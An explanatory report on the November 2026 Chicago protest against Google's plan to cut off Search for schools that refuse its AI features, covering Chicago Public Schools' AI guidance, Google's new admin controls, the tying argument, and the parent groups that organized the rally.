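# The protest outside Google's Chicago office over AI in schools, November 11, 2026

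## Google and AI in Chicago's public schools before November 2026

On Wednesday, November 11, 2026, about 30 parents, students and educators protested outside Google's office in the West Loop, just west of downtown Chicago. They wanted less artificial intelligence (AI) in classrooms. Earlier that month, Google had announced that schools that turned off its AI would also lose Google Search. The restriction mattered a good deal in Chicago, where the public schools rely on Google for much of their technology.

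### The school district and its board

Chicago Public Schools (CPS), the city's school district, had 304,687 students on the twentieth day of the 2026–27 school year, according to WTTW News' *CPS Enrollment Drops by 11K Students* (2026). The twentieth-day count is usually the official one. Enrollment was 11,537 lower than a year earlier, and down from 420,925 in 2005–06. CPS still regained its place as the third-largest district in the United States because Miami-Dade County's schools lost even more students in 2026. Macquline King is the chief executive of CPS.

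The Chicago Board of Education, which oversees the chief executive, was in transition when the protest took place. The mayor had controlled the schools for nearly 32 years. A transitional board followed, with 10 elected members and 11 appointed by the mayor, according to Axios' *First day catch up for Chicago Public Schools* (2025). In November 2026 voters chose all 21 members for the first time. Jessica Biggs, a former CPS teacher and principal who already sat on the board, won the presidency, the only citywide seat, according to WTTW News' *Meet the 21 Members of Chicago's First-Ever Fully Elected Board of Education* (2026). The winners take office in January 2027, and mayoral control formally ends on January 15, according to Chalkbeat's *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?* (2026). The old board therefore still had the power to set policy on the day of the protest.

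### What the schools use from Google

A Chromebook is a laptop that runs Google's operating system and works mostly through a web browser. Students sign in with a school-managed Google account. The same account gives them access to Drive for storing files, Docs for writing, and Google Classroom, where teachers post assignments and students hand them in. CPS depends on all of these and has invested heavily in Chromebooks, and its students use Google Search for homework and research, according to *Chicago Students Could Lose Google Search as District Weighs AI Ultimatum* (2026), an unsigned article on the local news site Focal News. In *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy* (2026), Monica Eng of Axios also wrote that CPS had built Google's technology deeply into its infrastructure.

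Google supplies this package to schools as Google Workspace for Education. A district's technology staff use a control panel, the Admin console, to decide which services students and employees can open. Google separates the core Workspace services, which its education terms cover, from "additional services" such as YouTube and Maps, which it built for the general public and which schools may allow for teaching. The console lists the setting for Search among the additional services, and Google treats Search as a consumer product even though students use it every day for schoolwork.

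If CPS left Google, it would have to replace several things at once, and Focal News judged that finding substitutes would be a major undertaking. CPS was also short of money, and its latest budget counted on $150 million that the state had not yet committed to provide.

### One homework question in four places

Generative AI is software that writes text or makes images on request. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example, and Anthropic's Claude is another. Google uses the name Gemini for both a family of AI models and the chatbot it built on them. A Chicago school that doesn't use the chatbot can still use the models through other Google products.

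Suppose a seventh grader has to explain why Chicago reversed the flow of its river. An ordinary Google search returns a list of links, perhaps to a museum, an encyclopedia and a local newspaper. The student has to open and read a few of them to learn that the river used to carry the city's sewage into Lake Michigan, where the city also got its drinking water.

An AI Overview is an AI-written summary that Google places above that list. Here it would answer the question about sewage and drinking water in a few sentences, with links to further reading. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* presents these summaries as a way to get the gist of a complicated question faster and as a starting point for exploring the links. Google designed them to appear only on searches where it expects them to add something. A student in a hurry can copy the summary without opening the links.

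AI Mode, which is one click from the main search page, is the part of Google Search where users converse with an AI instead of reading a list of links. Google says it splits a question into subtopics, searches for them all at once and combines the results into a single answer with links. For the question about the river, it might run one search on the sewage, another on the canal that engineers dug and a third on the towns downstream. The student can then ask a follow-up question or ask for the answer as a paragraph in simpler words, which could more or less serve as the finished homework. Google warns that AI Mode can misinterpret web pages or miss context, and advises users to check important information in more than one place.

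The Gemini chatbot is separate from Google's search page. Our seventh grader could give it the teacher's instructions and ask for a complete essay. Google has also added a Gemini tab to Classroom, which students can use, for example, to turn course materials into flashcards. Until August 2026, Google offered that tab only to students aged 18 and over. It then opened the chatbot in Classroom to all students from kindergarten up, and schools had little time to decide how to restrict or monitor it, as Jiang reported in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (2026).

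### Guidance in place of a policy

Chicago Public Schools (CPS) released an *AI Guidebook* in 2024, with guidance on generative AI for students, educators, administrators and the district's technology department. CPS described the guidebook as an initial approach that it would keep revising, and promised staff training to go with it in the 2024–25 school year. Focal News contrasted this guidance with a binding policy, which CPS did not have. Illinois published AI guidelines for school districts in 2026, but they impose no requirements. CPS noted that the state's guidelines cite its guidebook as a model.

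In its *AI General Guidance for All Stakeholders*, CPS tells people to assume that a company will train its models on whatever they type, unless the company has a privacy agreement with the district. It also tells them to treat AI output as a rough draft and check it for errors and bias. The district warns students against relying too much on AI for schoolwork or companionship, and suggests that a worried student talk to a trusted adult. It also lists age limits, which differ by product. OpenAI requires parental consent for ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17 and bars younger children, Anthropic bars everyone under 18 from Claude, and students need a parent's consent for Gemini. Parents can use their school's opt-out form to keep a child from using particular AI tools.

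The district's *AI Guidance for Educators and Staff* requires staff to use only AI tools that CPS has vetted and listed in its catalog of educational technology, and to have another activity ready for students whose families refuse AI. CPS certifies that the listed tools meet its privacy and security standards, but not that they meet the academic standards for accuracy, fairness and quality of output. It leaves teachers to check the catalog for badges that mark a tool's shortcomings.

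Chicago Public Schools named Google's Gemini the "District-approved chatbot" in *AI Tools*, its list of generative AI products, and offered Microsoft's Copilot as an alternative. Companies on the approved list signed contracts agreeing not to train their models on the district's data or store it. The district blocked unapproved AI products on its network, and approval of a new product could take up to a year and a half.

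The district was also encouraging its employees to use Gemini. On August 11, 2026, at a staff training event called *CPS Googlepalooza 2026*, teachers, clerks and support staff could join an online session on using Gemini to get through paperwork. The session's public sign-up page lists only four attendees, so the session is better evidence of the district's direction than of how many employees used Gemini.

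### Amira, the reading tutor

The AI tool that young children in CPS were most visibly using was Amira, a reading tutor that did not come from Google. It is meant for struggling readers, and children from kindergarten to eighth grade use it in many of the district's elementary schools. A CPS spokesperson told Axios (2026) that it was "evidence-based," and the district told Chalkbeat that it had shown promising results as a supplement to more traditional teaching.

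Amira records children as they speak, which is a large part of why some parents distrust it. Voice recordings are biometric data, meaning data about a person's body that can identify them. Cassie Creswell, a CPS parent and executive director of Illinois Families for Public Schools (IFPS), the parents' group that later led the November protest, objected that kindergartners were using a "tutor" that records their speech. CPS said Amira follows its guidance and kept it for the 2026–27 school year.

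### The Gemini plan for high schools

CPS had also considered giving high school students the Gemini chatbot through their Google Classroom accounts. According to the district's *Active Generative AI Pilots*, Google was building Gemini into Classroom and other applications, and CPS wanted to evaluate the new tools before it considered using them everywhere. Teachers at three schools tested the chatbot in an early-adopter program, and the district says no students had access during the test.

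In early August 2026, IFPS began telling parents that a rollout to high schoolers was coming. On August 13 it put up an online tool for parents to write to the district. In an August 18 Axios report, Creswell said CPS was "on the verge" of putting a chatbot that could do homework on every high school student's Chromebook. The district's spokesperson, Mary Ann Fergus, said in the same report that CPS was not installing AI chatbots for high schoolers to use.

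That same week, teachers learned that CPS had dropped the plan for the year, as Eng reported in *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year* (2026). IFPS thanked the district for a "rapid reversal" and suggested that its campaign had played a part. But CPS officials said they had already made the decision in May, after the district's AI committees raised doubts about whether schools were ready. In its statement to Chalkbeat, CPS described the rollout as only "an aspirational plan", which it had put on hold after hearing from teachers.

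Teachers heard the news days after the letter-writing began, which fits the parents' account but does not rule out the district's. Fergus's denial on August 18 would be expected if CPS had settled the matter in the spring, but CPS is the only source for the May date, and it had not told its teachers by the summer. The record shows at most that CPS disclosed the cancellation under pressure from parents, and it is unclear whether that pressure caused the cancellation.

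CPS did not rule Gemini out permanently. A district document that Eng quotes describes a new approach in which CPS works with individual schools on "potential rollouts tailored to their specific needs", so a high school could still get the chatbot during the school year.

### Why AI stayed in student search

Dropping the rollout kept the Gemini chatbot off high schoolers' accounts but changed nothing on the Google Search page, where AI Mode runs on the same Gemini models. Administrators can block the Gemini app, but they had no equivalent control for the AI in search. In *Feature Request*, a thread on Google's discussion forum, a school administrator complained that students could still reach the same kind of chatbot through the AI Mode button on every search page after the app was blocked. A reply confirmed that the console had no control for AI Mode and recommended filing a formal request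 for one.

The console does have a switch, misleadingly labeled "Search and Assistant", but a student whose administrator has turned it off can still search Google and still gets AI Overviews, as Google explains in *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*. Turning it off only stops Google from using information from the school account in searches and from saving searches to the account, so the student sees roughly what someone who isn't signed in would see. This helps an administrator who wants to protect students' data, but not one who wants students to get a plain list of links.

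Google kept Gemini in Classroom from students under 18 until August 2026, but it opened AI Mode to school accounts as soon as the feature launched in 2025. The company confirmed in 2026 that the AI in search works the same way for all users, according to The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google's AI Search poses an "unacceptable risk" to students*. A 13-year-old in Chicago without access to the Gemini chatbot at school could therefore still converse with a Gemini model through the search page.

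The remaining workarounds were crude. A student can add "-ai" to a query to get results without an AI response, but has to do so every time, and the students most tempted to copy an answer have the least reason to do it. A school can also block Google's search site altogether, but Amanda Bickerstaff of AI for Education, which advises schools on AI, questioned that option when speaking to reporters: "What are you going to say? That kids can't search the web?"

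A district can also try to hide the AI parts of the page with a content filter, software that blocks pages, or parts of pages, on student accounts and devices. In November, CPS was looking for a way to do this. It was already blocking generative AI tools on student accounts, CBS News reported in *Chicago Public Schools blocks generative AI on student account*. But it had not yet found a way to suppress the AI Overview, according to Seminera (2026), in *Google warned school districts about disabling AI mode for its search engine*. In the invitation to their protest, Action Network's *No to Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools*, IFPS and its allies mentioned the canceled chatbot and pointed out that AI Mode and AI Overviews were still part of every CPS student's Google account.

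## How Google tied search to AI, and what "search block" meant

Google announced new controls for school accounts on Tuesday, November 3, 2026, eight days before the protest in Chicago. Chris Phillips, the company's vice president and general manager for education, described them in a blog post, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026). Google presented them as a way to give schools more control over its tools. *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) described them as an "on/off" switch for AI, but switching AI off would also turn off Google's search engine.

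The controls apply to K-12 accounts, which schools manage for students from kindergarten through twelfth grade. They do not affect searches a child makes from a personal account at home.

### The settings, step by step

The new controls cover four products: Google Search, the Gemini chatbot, Gemini in Classroom and a separate AI service called Gemini Notebook. All four will be "entirely off" for students until an administrator turns them on, according to the company's statement in Rojas's *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (2026). Students in a district that doesn't change the setting will therefore lose Search, even if the district has no objection to AI. The educator David Ross put the new default at the top of his summary for colleagues, *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* (2026).

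Turning off Search will also restrict students more than it does now. Administrators can already disable Search, as Google tells parents in its *Guardians guide to AI in education*, but students can still search afterwards. Phillips told the New York Times that if a school bans AI tools, its students "will not have access to Search" and will see a message from their school that it isn't available. The seventh grader with the question about the Chicago River would get a notice and no links. Because the notice comes from the school, the student might never learn that Google made the rule. Google promised to give schools the details later, so it is not yet clear how the company will block a page that people can normally open without an account.

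An administrator who turns Search on must also choose between two versions, neither of which is a plain list of links. Tsai's *Google Ties Search in Schools to Gemini* (2026) quotes a report by Al Landes that describes both. One is much like the public page, with AI Overviews and AI chat. In the other, Guided Learning, Gemini asks a series of questions instead of giving the answer. It might ask our seventh grader what the city was putting into the river, then where the city got its drinking water, and leave the student to connect the two. A teacher may well prefer this to a finished paragraph, but the student is still talking to a generative AI model.

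Parents may also have some say. Google's *GfE guide to AI in education* says that administrators manage services outside the core school package, which include Search, "with parental consent". But consent only lets parents accept or refuse what Google offers, and Google does not offer Search without AI.

Google had some evidence in favor of Guided Learning. Google DeepMind, its AI research laboratory, ran an eight-week randomized trial with partners in Sierra Leone, involving 1,763 junior secondary students at 12 schools. Rojas reported that students who used Guided Learning in Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations in math over the control group, which the researchers equate with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. Students already strong in math gained the most. But the trial tested a tutor inside the Gemini chatbot, so it doesn't show whether the AI summaries at the top of results in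 the ordinary version of Search help children learn.

Most schools could not have chosen Guided Learning in Search when the Chicago parents protested. Google planned to start with a pilot at selected American schools later in November.

Google would impose the restriction early in 2027, according to the New York Times report that Slashdot's *Google Will Turn Off Search For Schools That Reject AI* (2026) summarizes. EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Put Search and Gemini Behind School Admin Controls* (2026) noted on November 6 that the company had not set an effective date. The protesters on November 11 were therefore objecting to a planned restriction, and no student in Chicago had yet lost access to Google Search because of it.

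### What Google changed later the same day

The first reports differed on what would make a school lose Search. AP's *Google Will Cut Off Search Access For Students* (2026) said schools would lose it if they opted out of AI "altogether". AppleInsider's *If schools turn off Google's AI, Search dies with it* (2026) said rejecting Gemini would be enough. The difference mattered in Chicago because CPS had just dropped its plan to give high schoolers the Gemini chatbot. If AppleInsider was right, CPS might have had to bring the chatbot back to keep Search.

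Google rejected that reading the same day. It said in a post on X that administrators could enable Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search independently of one another, according to *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026), from the upstate New York news site FingerLakes1. Eng, writing on November 9, placed the change in the previous week, which is consistent with this timeline.

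| | As AppleInsider first reported it | After Google's post later on November 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Off until an administrator acts | Search, Gemini, Gemini in Classroom, Gemini Notebook | The same four |
| A school refuses the Gemini chatbot | It loses Google Search | It can still turn on Google Search |
| A school refuses AI in search results | It loses Google Search | It loses Google Search |

Eng wrote that Google "retreated on the Gemini part" after the backlash, but Google told the technology site Ars Technica that it had clarified its policy without changing it. Phillips's statement to the New York Times fits either account, because a school that "bans AI tools" could be refusing only the chatbot or every product with AI in it, including Search. Google may have changed its mind within hours, or it may have explained its policy badly that morning. Either way, administrators can keep Gemini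 off and Search on, but Search will still include AI.

Some outlets kept describing the original version of the rule. The November 6 headline of Rogelberg (2026), *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*, made no exception for schools that turned off only the chatbot. On November 12, TechSpot's *Chicago schools tell Google they'd rather lose Search* reported that schools would have to accept the company's "AI services" to keep their search engine. As late as November 27, Tsai quoted a Futurism article that described Google as revoking Search from any school looking to restrict AI. Any of these could easily lead a reader to conclude, wrongly, that a school must take the Gemini chatbot.

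Other accounts got the rule right. By November 4, Sunny K S's *Accept AI or Lose Search?*, in the Indian magazine Open, had explained that schools could switch off Google's AI tools but could not have Search without AI. A photo caption in Carrillo's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (NPR, 2026) linked the loss of Search to refusing AI Overviews. On December 1, Merod's *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (2026) described the choice as Search with AI "or not at all", so Google had not softened the rule any further in the four weeks after its post. By then the argument had narrowed to the AI summaries. Altavena's *A big fight over a little box of text* (2026) reported that software companies were competing to sell districts a way around them.

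### Google's reasons, and the "-ai" query

Phillips explained to the New York Times that "search and AI are deeply integrated," a line TechRadar used as its headline. He could have meant that Google uses AI behind the scenes to interpret queries and rank pages, or he could have meant the text that Google's models write for users in AI Overviews and AI Mode. The parents and school boards were objecting to that text, and nobody in the dispute was asking Google to rank web pages without machine learning.

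A seventh grader who searches for "why did Chicago reverse its river -ai" gets links but no AI summary. Many ordinary searches have no summary either. Google can therefore answer a query and rank the pages without adding a summary, at least one search at a time.

The experiment doesn't refute everything Phillips might have meant. The ranking of the links may still depend on AI after the summary is gone, and a setting that works reliably for millions of student accounts takes more engineering than a code at the end of a query. Google would have to maintain it and make sure that AI Mode stayed off too. But Google was already preparing to do similar work for Guided Learning, which is also a special version of Search for schools. According to Merod, Los Angeles has used another company's app to block AI Overviews since September, so at least one very large district has found Google's results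 worth having without them. On this evidence, Google has chosen not to offer schools a search page without AI summaries. "Deeply integrated" describes how the company wants its product to work, but doesn't show that it couldn't work otherwise.

Google had defended that choice before. When Axios asked in 2025 why users couldn't turn AI Overviews off for good, Google representative Mara Harris replied that people find them "so helpful that they come back and search on Google more often." That is evidence that the summaries are popular, but weaker evidence that they are good for a child doing homework, because a student who copies the summary without opening a link also has every reason to come back the next day. Popularity is also an odd reason to make the feature compulsory, since schools that found it helpful would presumably leave it on.

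In July 2026, after the child advocacy group Common Sense Media criticized Google's AI search, Google spokesman Davis Thomson told Education Week (2026) that the AI features were an "incredibly useful way for kids and teens to learn". The company also said it could not replicate many of the group's results. Thomson said parents "have controls to turn Search off", but he mentioned no way to turn off only the AI. Google would offer schools much the same choice four months later.

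Google has not answered the question directly since. When Axios asked in November why the company wouldn't give schools an AI-free search, Google's representatives referred the reporter to Phillips's blog post, which, Eng wrote, "fails to address the question." Others have suggested commercial motives. An education technology critic quoted by Rogelberg thought Google was "doubling down" to get people to use AI and could see no reason for it "from a pure learning angle". This is plausible, given that Google has put AI into most of its products, but it is still a guess.

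### The monopoly argument

Lina Khan wrote on social media that "Google is using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI." Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, under President Biden.

Antitrust lawyers call this tying. A company that dominates the market for one product refuses to supply it unless the customer also takes a second one, which the customer might otherwise have refused or bought elsewhere. Here the first product is web search and the second is generative AI. The argument depends on Google being dominant in search, and Khan could cite the August 2024 ruling in *United States v. Google*, in which a federal judge, Amit Mehta, found that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. If schools had several equally good search engines to choose from, some would leave Google rather than accept its condition,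 but schools that feel they can't do without Google end up with AI in classrooms whose teachers didn't ask for it.

The tying argument is weakest on whether Search and AI Overviews are two products. A car dealer who won't sell a car without its engine isn't tying anything. If AI Overviews are simply part of how Google Search now works, then Google is offering one product that schools can accept or refuse, and "deeply integrated" would help the company most on this point. But the "-ai" query suggests the two are separable, since Google already serves results without the summary to anyone who knows to use it. The November 3 clarification also matters because Gemini is plainly a separate product, with its own app and its own switch. A rule that made schools accept Gemini to keep Search would have been a much clearer case of tying than the rule that remained.

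Schools can also use other search engines. Ross reminded teachers that losing Google Search does not mean losing research on the internet, though a district would have to check any replacement's AI features and privacy practices, and whether it works with the school's other systems. CPS said it would "look to other search solutions" if it couldn't get Google's without the AI. Google did not threaten to take away Chromebooks, Docs or Classroom, but Eng saw leverage in schools' dependence on them. A district that has built its classrooms around one company will find it awkward to send students elsewhere for search.

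Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called the move "extortion". Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, said that "no corporation should have the power to dictate how we teach our children." His objection was about who decides how children are taught, so it would apply even if Google had strong competitors. The issue was also a practical one for him, because the city's schools had barred students from preschool through eighth grade from using generative AI for the 2026–27 school year.

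Los Angeles had gone further and temporarily blocked generative AI tools on student devices in every grade. The two cities are among Google's largest school customers, and Landes noted that both had restricted AI while relying on Google Search for student research. The new rule would end that arrangement on school accounts. Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, told a committee meeting on November 13 that the timing was "not coincidental" and accused Google of trying to "hold school districts hostage". Melinda Person, the president of New York's statewide teachers' union, had also used the hostage metaphor.

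The order of events supports Gonez to a degree. The two cities set their limits for the school year that began in late summer, and Google announced its condition in November. Google says it acted after "listening to schools, teachers, leading researchers and policymakers" who wanted more control, and turning Gemini off by default is a real concession to them. It had opened the chatbot in Classroom to children of all ages only in August. The company may well have been giving way on the chatbot while refusing to do so on search, which would explain both halves of the announcement even if Google did not aim it at any one city.

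### The "search block" in the CBS headline

Before the Chicago protest, CBS's local newsroom published an article headlined *Protest against AI in schools, search block planned outside Google's Chicago office Wednesday*. A hurried reader could take this to mean that the protesters had planned both a protest and a "search block" for Wednesday, perhaps a blockade of the building or a collective refusal to use Google.

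The grammar allows another reading. American headline writers often use a comma in place of "and", so the protest could be against both AI in schools and a search block. In that reading, only the protest is "planned", and the search block is something Google is doing to schools.

The second reading is correct. CBS News wrote in its description of the page that parents, students and teachers planned to protest "over the company's restriction of Google search in schools and embedded generative AI." The restriction of search corresponds to the headline's "search block", and the embedded AI to its "AI in schools". The web address of the accompanying video refers to a "parent rally over Google AI search changes for schools" and doesn't mention a blockade. CBS's national newsroom had also published *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools*, where "block" refers to what schools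 do to the AI. An editor short of space could have shortened this to "search block".

This interpretation is based on the headline, the description and the video's address, not on the text of the Chicago article. The organizers' plans are consistent with it. Their invitation announced a rally and a press conference, and Eng described the event as a rally in a park followed by a protest outside Google's office. Neither the invitation nor Eng mentioned blocking anything. The phrase "search block" was also slightly premature, because on the day of the protest Google had not yet blocked search in any school under the new rule.

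## Who organized the protest, what happened and how many came

Illinois Families for Public Schools (IFPS), the parents' group that had campaigned against the Gemini chatbot in August, led the Chicago protest. Eng reported two days beforehand that IFPS activists would hold the rally. Seminera, who covered the protest for Chalkbeat, named only IFPS in the caption to a photograph of the crowd. The website Four Norms advertised the protest as one of six around the country and gave a single list of eight organizers for all six cities. IFPS is the only group on that list with Illinois in its name.

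### The parents' group that led it

IFPS is a statewide advocacy group founded in 2016. In the League of Women Voters of Illinois' media release *Coalition Urges Governor Pritzker To Say No To Federal School Vouchers* (2026), it describes itself as "the voice of public school families in Springfield", the state capital. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely but whose donors can't take a tax deduction for their gifts.

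The group is very small. Cause IQ's *Illinois Families for Public Schools*, a profile based on tax filings, lists income of $12,696 for 2023, all from grants and contributions, and spending of $50,290. The group presumably covered the difference from savings, and it ended the year with $11,074 in assets. It had no full-time employees, and Cassie Creswell, whom reporters call its executive director, is listed as an unpaid president. For 2024 the group filed only the short notice allowed for nonprofits that normally take in $50,000 or less, so it had probably not found a large donor by then.

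It is not clear who gave the money. Nonprofits of this kind don't have to name their donors publicly, and the one grantmaker in the profile, a Chicago disability charity, is listed with a grant of $0. A union or a foundation may have contributed, but $12,696 would not pay for a professional campaign. The figures also date from three years before the protest, and IFPS may have raised more in 2026, when AI in schools became a prominent issue in Chicago.

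Much of the group's earlier work was not about AI. It trained parents to phone and visit legislators, and DEY's *An Advocacy Resource* credits it with getting a state law on recess passed. It also told parents how to withdraw their children from state tests. In January 2026 it was one of 46 organizations that signed a letter asking Governor Pritzker to keep Illinois out of a new federal voucher program, which would help families pay for private schools. Creswell was the press contact for the letter, and the other signers included two statewide teachers' unions.

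The older campaign with the clearest link to the Google protest was about children's data. In March 2024 Creswell told the Illinois State Board of Education that the College Board, which runs the SAT, was illegally selling Illinois students' data, and asked the state board to make sure that new testing contracts stopped this. Her remarks are on the Illinois Families for Public Schools website, under *Action Alert*. The group's statement of principles, *Here's what we believe about Illinois' public schools*, holds that "the price of a public education can't be a child's personal data." The organizers used a slightly reworded version of this sentence in their invitation to the Google protest, adding children's mental health and lives.

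In August 2026, IFPS took the issue into the school board election by asking candidates to sign a pledge that included a three-year moratorium on generative AI in the city's schools. About half of the 45 candidates signed, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago school board candidates sign pledge to ban AI use in schools* (2026). The signers included most of the candidates backed by the Chicago Teachers Union and some without ties to the union, including Jessica Biggs, according to Axios' *School board candidates split on AI use limits* (2026). Eng counted at least 11 signers among the winners, a majority of the 21-member board. The pledge also led to a local television interview with Creswell, the source for FOX Chicago's *Parent group pushes for tighter AI limits in Chicago schools*. By the time of the protest, IFPS had a good deal of influence over Chicago's school politics despite having almost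 no money.

### Schools Beyond Screens

Schools Beyond Screens is a newer and much larger organization. Fewer than a dozen parents in the Los Angeles school district started it in 2025. Its policy director, Kate Brody, said in Axios' *Some San Diego parents are pushing schools to further limit screens* (2026) that it had thousands of parents and educators nationwide by June 2026. It is a nonprofit with local chapters, but it is not clear who funds it.

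Schools Beyond Screens had its best-known success in Los Angeles, where it worked with the school board on a resolution that limits screen time in class and takes school-issued devices away from children in first grade and below. The district also agreed to audit its education technology contracts, which the teachers' union valued at $1.6 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Local chapters have since taken up their own causes. San Diego parents proposed daily and weekly limits on screen time and a block on YouTube, and Schools Beyond Screens DC asked Washington's schools not to renew their contract for i-Ready, a testing and lesson program.

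The group was also active in Chicago by November. Karen Zaccor, a reelected member of the Chicago school board, told Eng that she was working with IFPS and Schools Beyond Screens on a resolution to put before the board in the coming months. It is unclear whether the group's Chicago members brought many of the protesters or the group did little more than let its name be used. Four Norms lists the organization by its national name and doesn't say which rallies it worked on. The Chicago invitation mentions it only as the source of a free link to a newspaper article.

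### Four Norms and the six-city campaign

Four Norms runs a website where parents can find local groups, draw up agreements with other families and copy campaign templates. On November 9, two days before the protests, it published *No Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools Protest, November 11*, with a time and an address for each of the six cities. The list of organizers did not include Four Norms. It seems to have publicized rallies that other groups were already planning, and it offered to add any city where someone could gather "a few parents with signs" near a Google office. The campaign page names no funder.

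Four Norms put the page together quickly. The Chicago address still had a placeholder instead of a ZIP code, and the sign-up link for Boulder, Colorado, did not work.

The Chicago protest seems to have come first, though a reader of that page could easily take it for the local branch of a national campaign. The Chicago invitation, on the organizing site Action Network, says Google's demand came "this week", so someone wrote it within days of the November 3 announcement. Four Norms and the New York organizers both wrote "last week". The web addresses also suggest that Chicago came first. The Portland and Los Angeles invitations use the same address as Chicago's, with a "2" and a "3" added at the end, as a website might do when a title is already taken.

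The New York invitation, Action Network's *Tell Google* (2026), has a different title and came from a local coalition that wants a moratorium on AI in that city's schools. But it repeats whole sentences from the Chicago text, including one, drawn from IFPS's own principles, about the price of a public education. IFPS probably drafted much of the language that the other cities used. The groups could also have written a common text together, which Chicago posted first, but even then IFPS would have helped create the national campaign rather than joined it later.

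The other groups on the list were more visible elsewhere. The AI Moratorium Coalition, Comix Action and Distraction Free Schools all had people at the New York rally, and the Massachusetts AI Action Network is based in Massachusetts. Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, isn't on the list, although the Chicago invitation quotes its director, Josh Golin.

### The afternoon of November 11

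The organizers planned for people to gather at 3 pm in Mary Bartelme Park, at 115 South Sangamon Street, and hold a press conference at 4 pm outside Google's office at 309 North Morgan Street, about half a mile north. Eng gave the same times, but the national Four Norms page listed only the 4 pm event.

Seminera's photograph from the day shows students and adults outside a Google building in the rain, and the caption identifies them as IFPS and a mix of CPS students, parents and school board members. TechSpot, which drew on Chalkbeat's reporting, also mentions educators. The 3 pm gathering, the walk from the park and the exact start time of the press conference are known only from the plans. Seminera was there, and the article appeared at 8:34 that evening, Chicago time.

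The caption doesn't include the school board members' names or whether they were already on the board or had just won seats. Nothing in it places Zaccor at the protest, though her work with IFPS makes her an obvious guess. One identified student, Reese Mackey, a junior at Kenwood Academy High School, told a reporter that students were owed lessons and feedback from people, not a bot.

The protesters chanted, "Hey Google, nice try. We don't want your Gemini." "Hey Google" is the phrase that wakes Google's voice assistant. TechSpot printed the full chant without saying which city it came from, but Chalkbeat's headline attributes the second half to the Chicago protesters. Gemini was a slightly odd target because schools could refuse the chatbot and still keep Search, although Gemini models also run AI Mode in Search.

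It is uncertain whether the students outside Google's Chicago office had the day off or had come from school. November 11 is Veterans Day, a federal holiday, and Four Norms urged parents to bring their children because "many students are off school". But its appeal was addressed to families in six cities and did not say which districts had closed. The organizers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, chose 11 am, when children would normally be in class, but the 3 pm start in Chicago would have suited many students even on an ordinary school day.

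The protest seems to have been peaceful. The organizers had announced a family-friendly event with homemade signs, and TechSpot mentions no arrests or blocked entrances. Chalkbeat would be unlikely to focus its headline on a chant, as it did, if either had happened.

There is no sign that anyone from the Chicago office came out to answer the protesters. Eng had asked Google about the protest beforehand and had not received a response. A company spokesperson commented on Search in classrooms for the news coverage, but TechSpot presents the comment as a statement rather than a reply to protesters on the sidewalk.

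### About 30 people

TechSpot also puts attendance at about 30, but its writer, Rob Thubron, relied on Chalkbeat, so the figure most likely comes from Seminera and should not count as a second estimate. Eng and CBS News published their previews before the protest, so they could not check the number. A reporter can count a crowd of that size by eye, so the true number is unlikely to have been, say, 15 or 60.

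The New York rally was somewhat larger. *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools* (Pak, 2026), a photographer's account that openly sides with the protesters, puts attendance at about 50. A sympathetic observer has more reason to round up than down, so the gap between the two cities may have been smaller than reported. New York also had politicians to draw attention to it, including state senator Andrew Gounardes, and at least two broadcasters interviewed protesters there.

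The table lists the rallies in the order they were due to begin, with the start times Four Norms published and any reported attendance.

| City | Planned start, local time | Planned start, Chicago time | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | 11:00 am | 10:00 am | Unknown |
| New York | 3:00 pm | 2:00 pm | About 50 |
| Portland, Oregon | 1:00 pm | 3:00 pm | Unknown |
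| Chicago | 4:00 pm | 4:00 pm | About 30 |
| Boulder, Colorado | 4:00 pm | 5:00 pm | Unknown |
| Los Angeles (Venice) | 3:30 pm | 5:30 pm | Unknown |

Reports also disagree about which cities took part. Seminera mentioned only Cambridge and Chicago. Ten days later, Carrillo and Schmitz (2026) counted six cities in the NPR story *Google employees protest AI in schools policy*, matching the number on the Four Norms page. Pak named seven, adding Durham to the six.

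These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Chalkbeat also left out New York, where Pak photographed the crowd, so its omission of Boulder, Portland and Los Angeles is weak evidence that nothing happened there. Durham could have joined after November 9, since Four Norms was still inviting new cities. But Pak was in New York all afternoon and may have got the other cities' names from the organizers, and NPR's figure of six may be the number of protests planned, not the number held. There are witnesses for Chicago and New York, and the evidence for Cambridge is Chalkbeat's report and a Boston Globe article that Pak links to. The evidence for the other cities is weaker, especially for Boulder, which had no working sign-up link two days before the protest, and Durham, which was never on the published list.

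Thirty people is a small crowd for a district with more than 300,000 students. Four Norms had told parents who wondered whether it was worth going, "Ten parents with signs is a story. Fifty is a movement." The Chicago turnout was halfway between the two. Rain probably kept some people away, and the organizers had only about a week to prepare after Google's announcement. The turnout is also a poor measure of IFPS's support in Chicago, because nearly 30 school board candidates had signed its pledge.

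## What the parents and students demanded

Carrillo and Schmitz reported that protesters in all six cities asked Google to let schools use Search without AI, and that more than 550 Google employees had signed a petition for the same thing. According to Focal News, IFPS and the Chicago chapter of Schools Beyond Screens wanted Chicago Public Schools to place a three-year moratorium on AI, adopt a clear and consistent district policy, and limit screen time in all grades. Four Norms called on school boards and elected officials across the country to stop letting technology companies have more say in public schools than the people who know the children best.

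| Demand | Addressed to | What granting it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search without AI | Google | A version of Search for school accounts with no AI Overviews or AI Mode |
| Three-year moratorium on generative AI | CPS and its board | Most likely a board vote, and a decision on which products count |
| Clear and consistent AI policy | CPS and its board | Binding rules in place of the current guidance |
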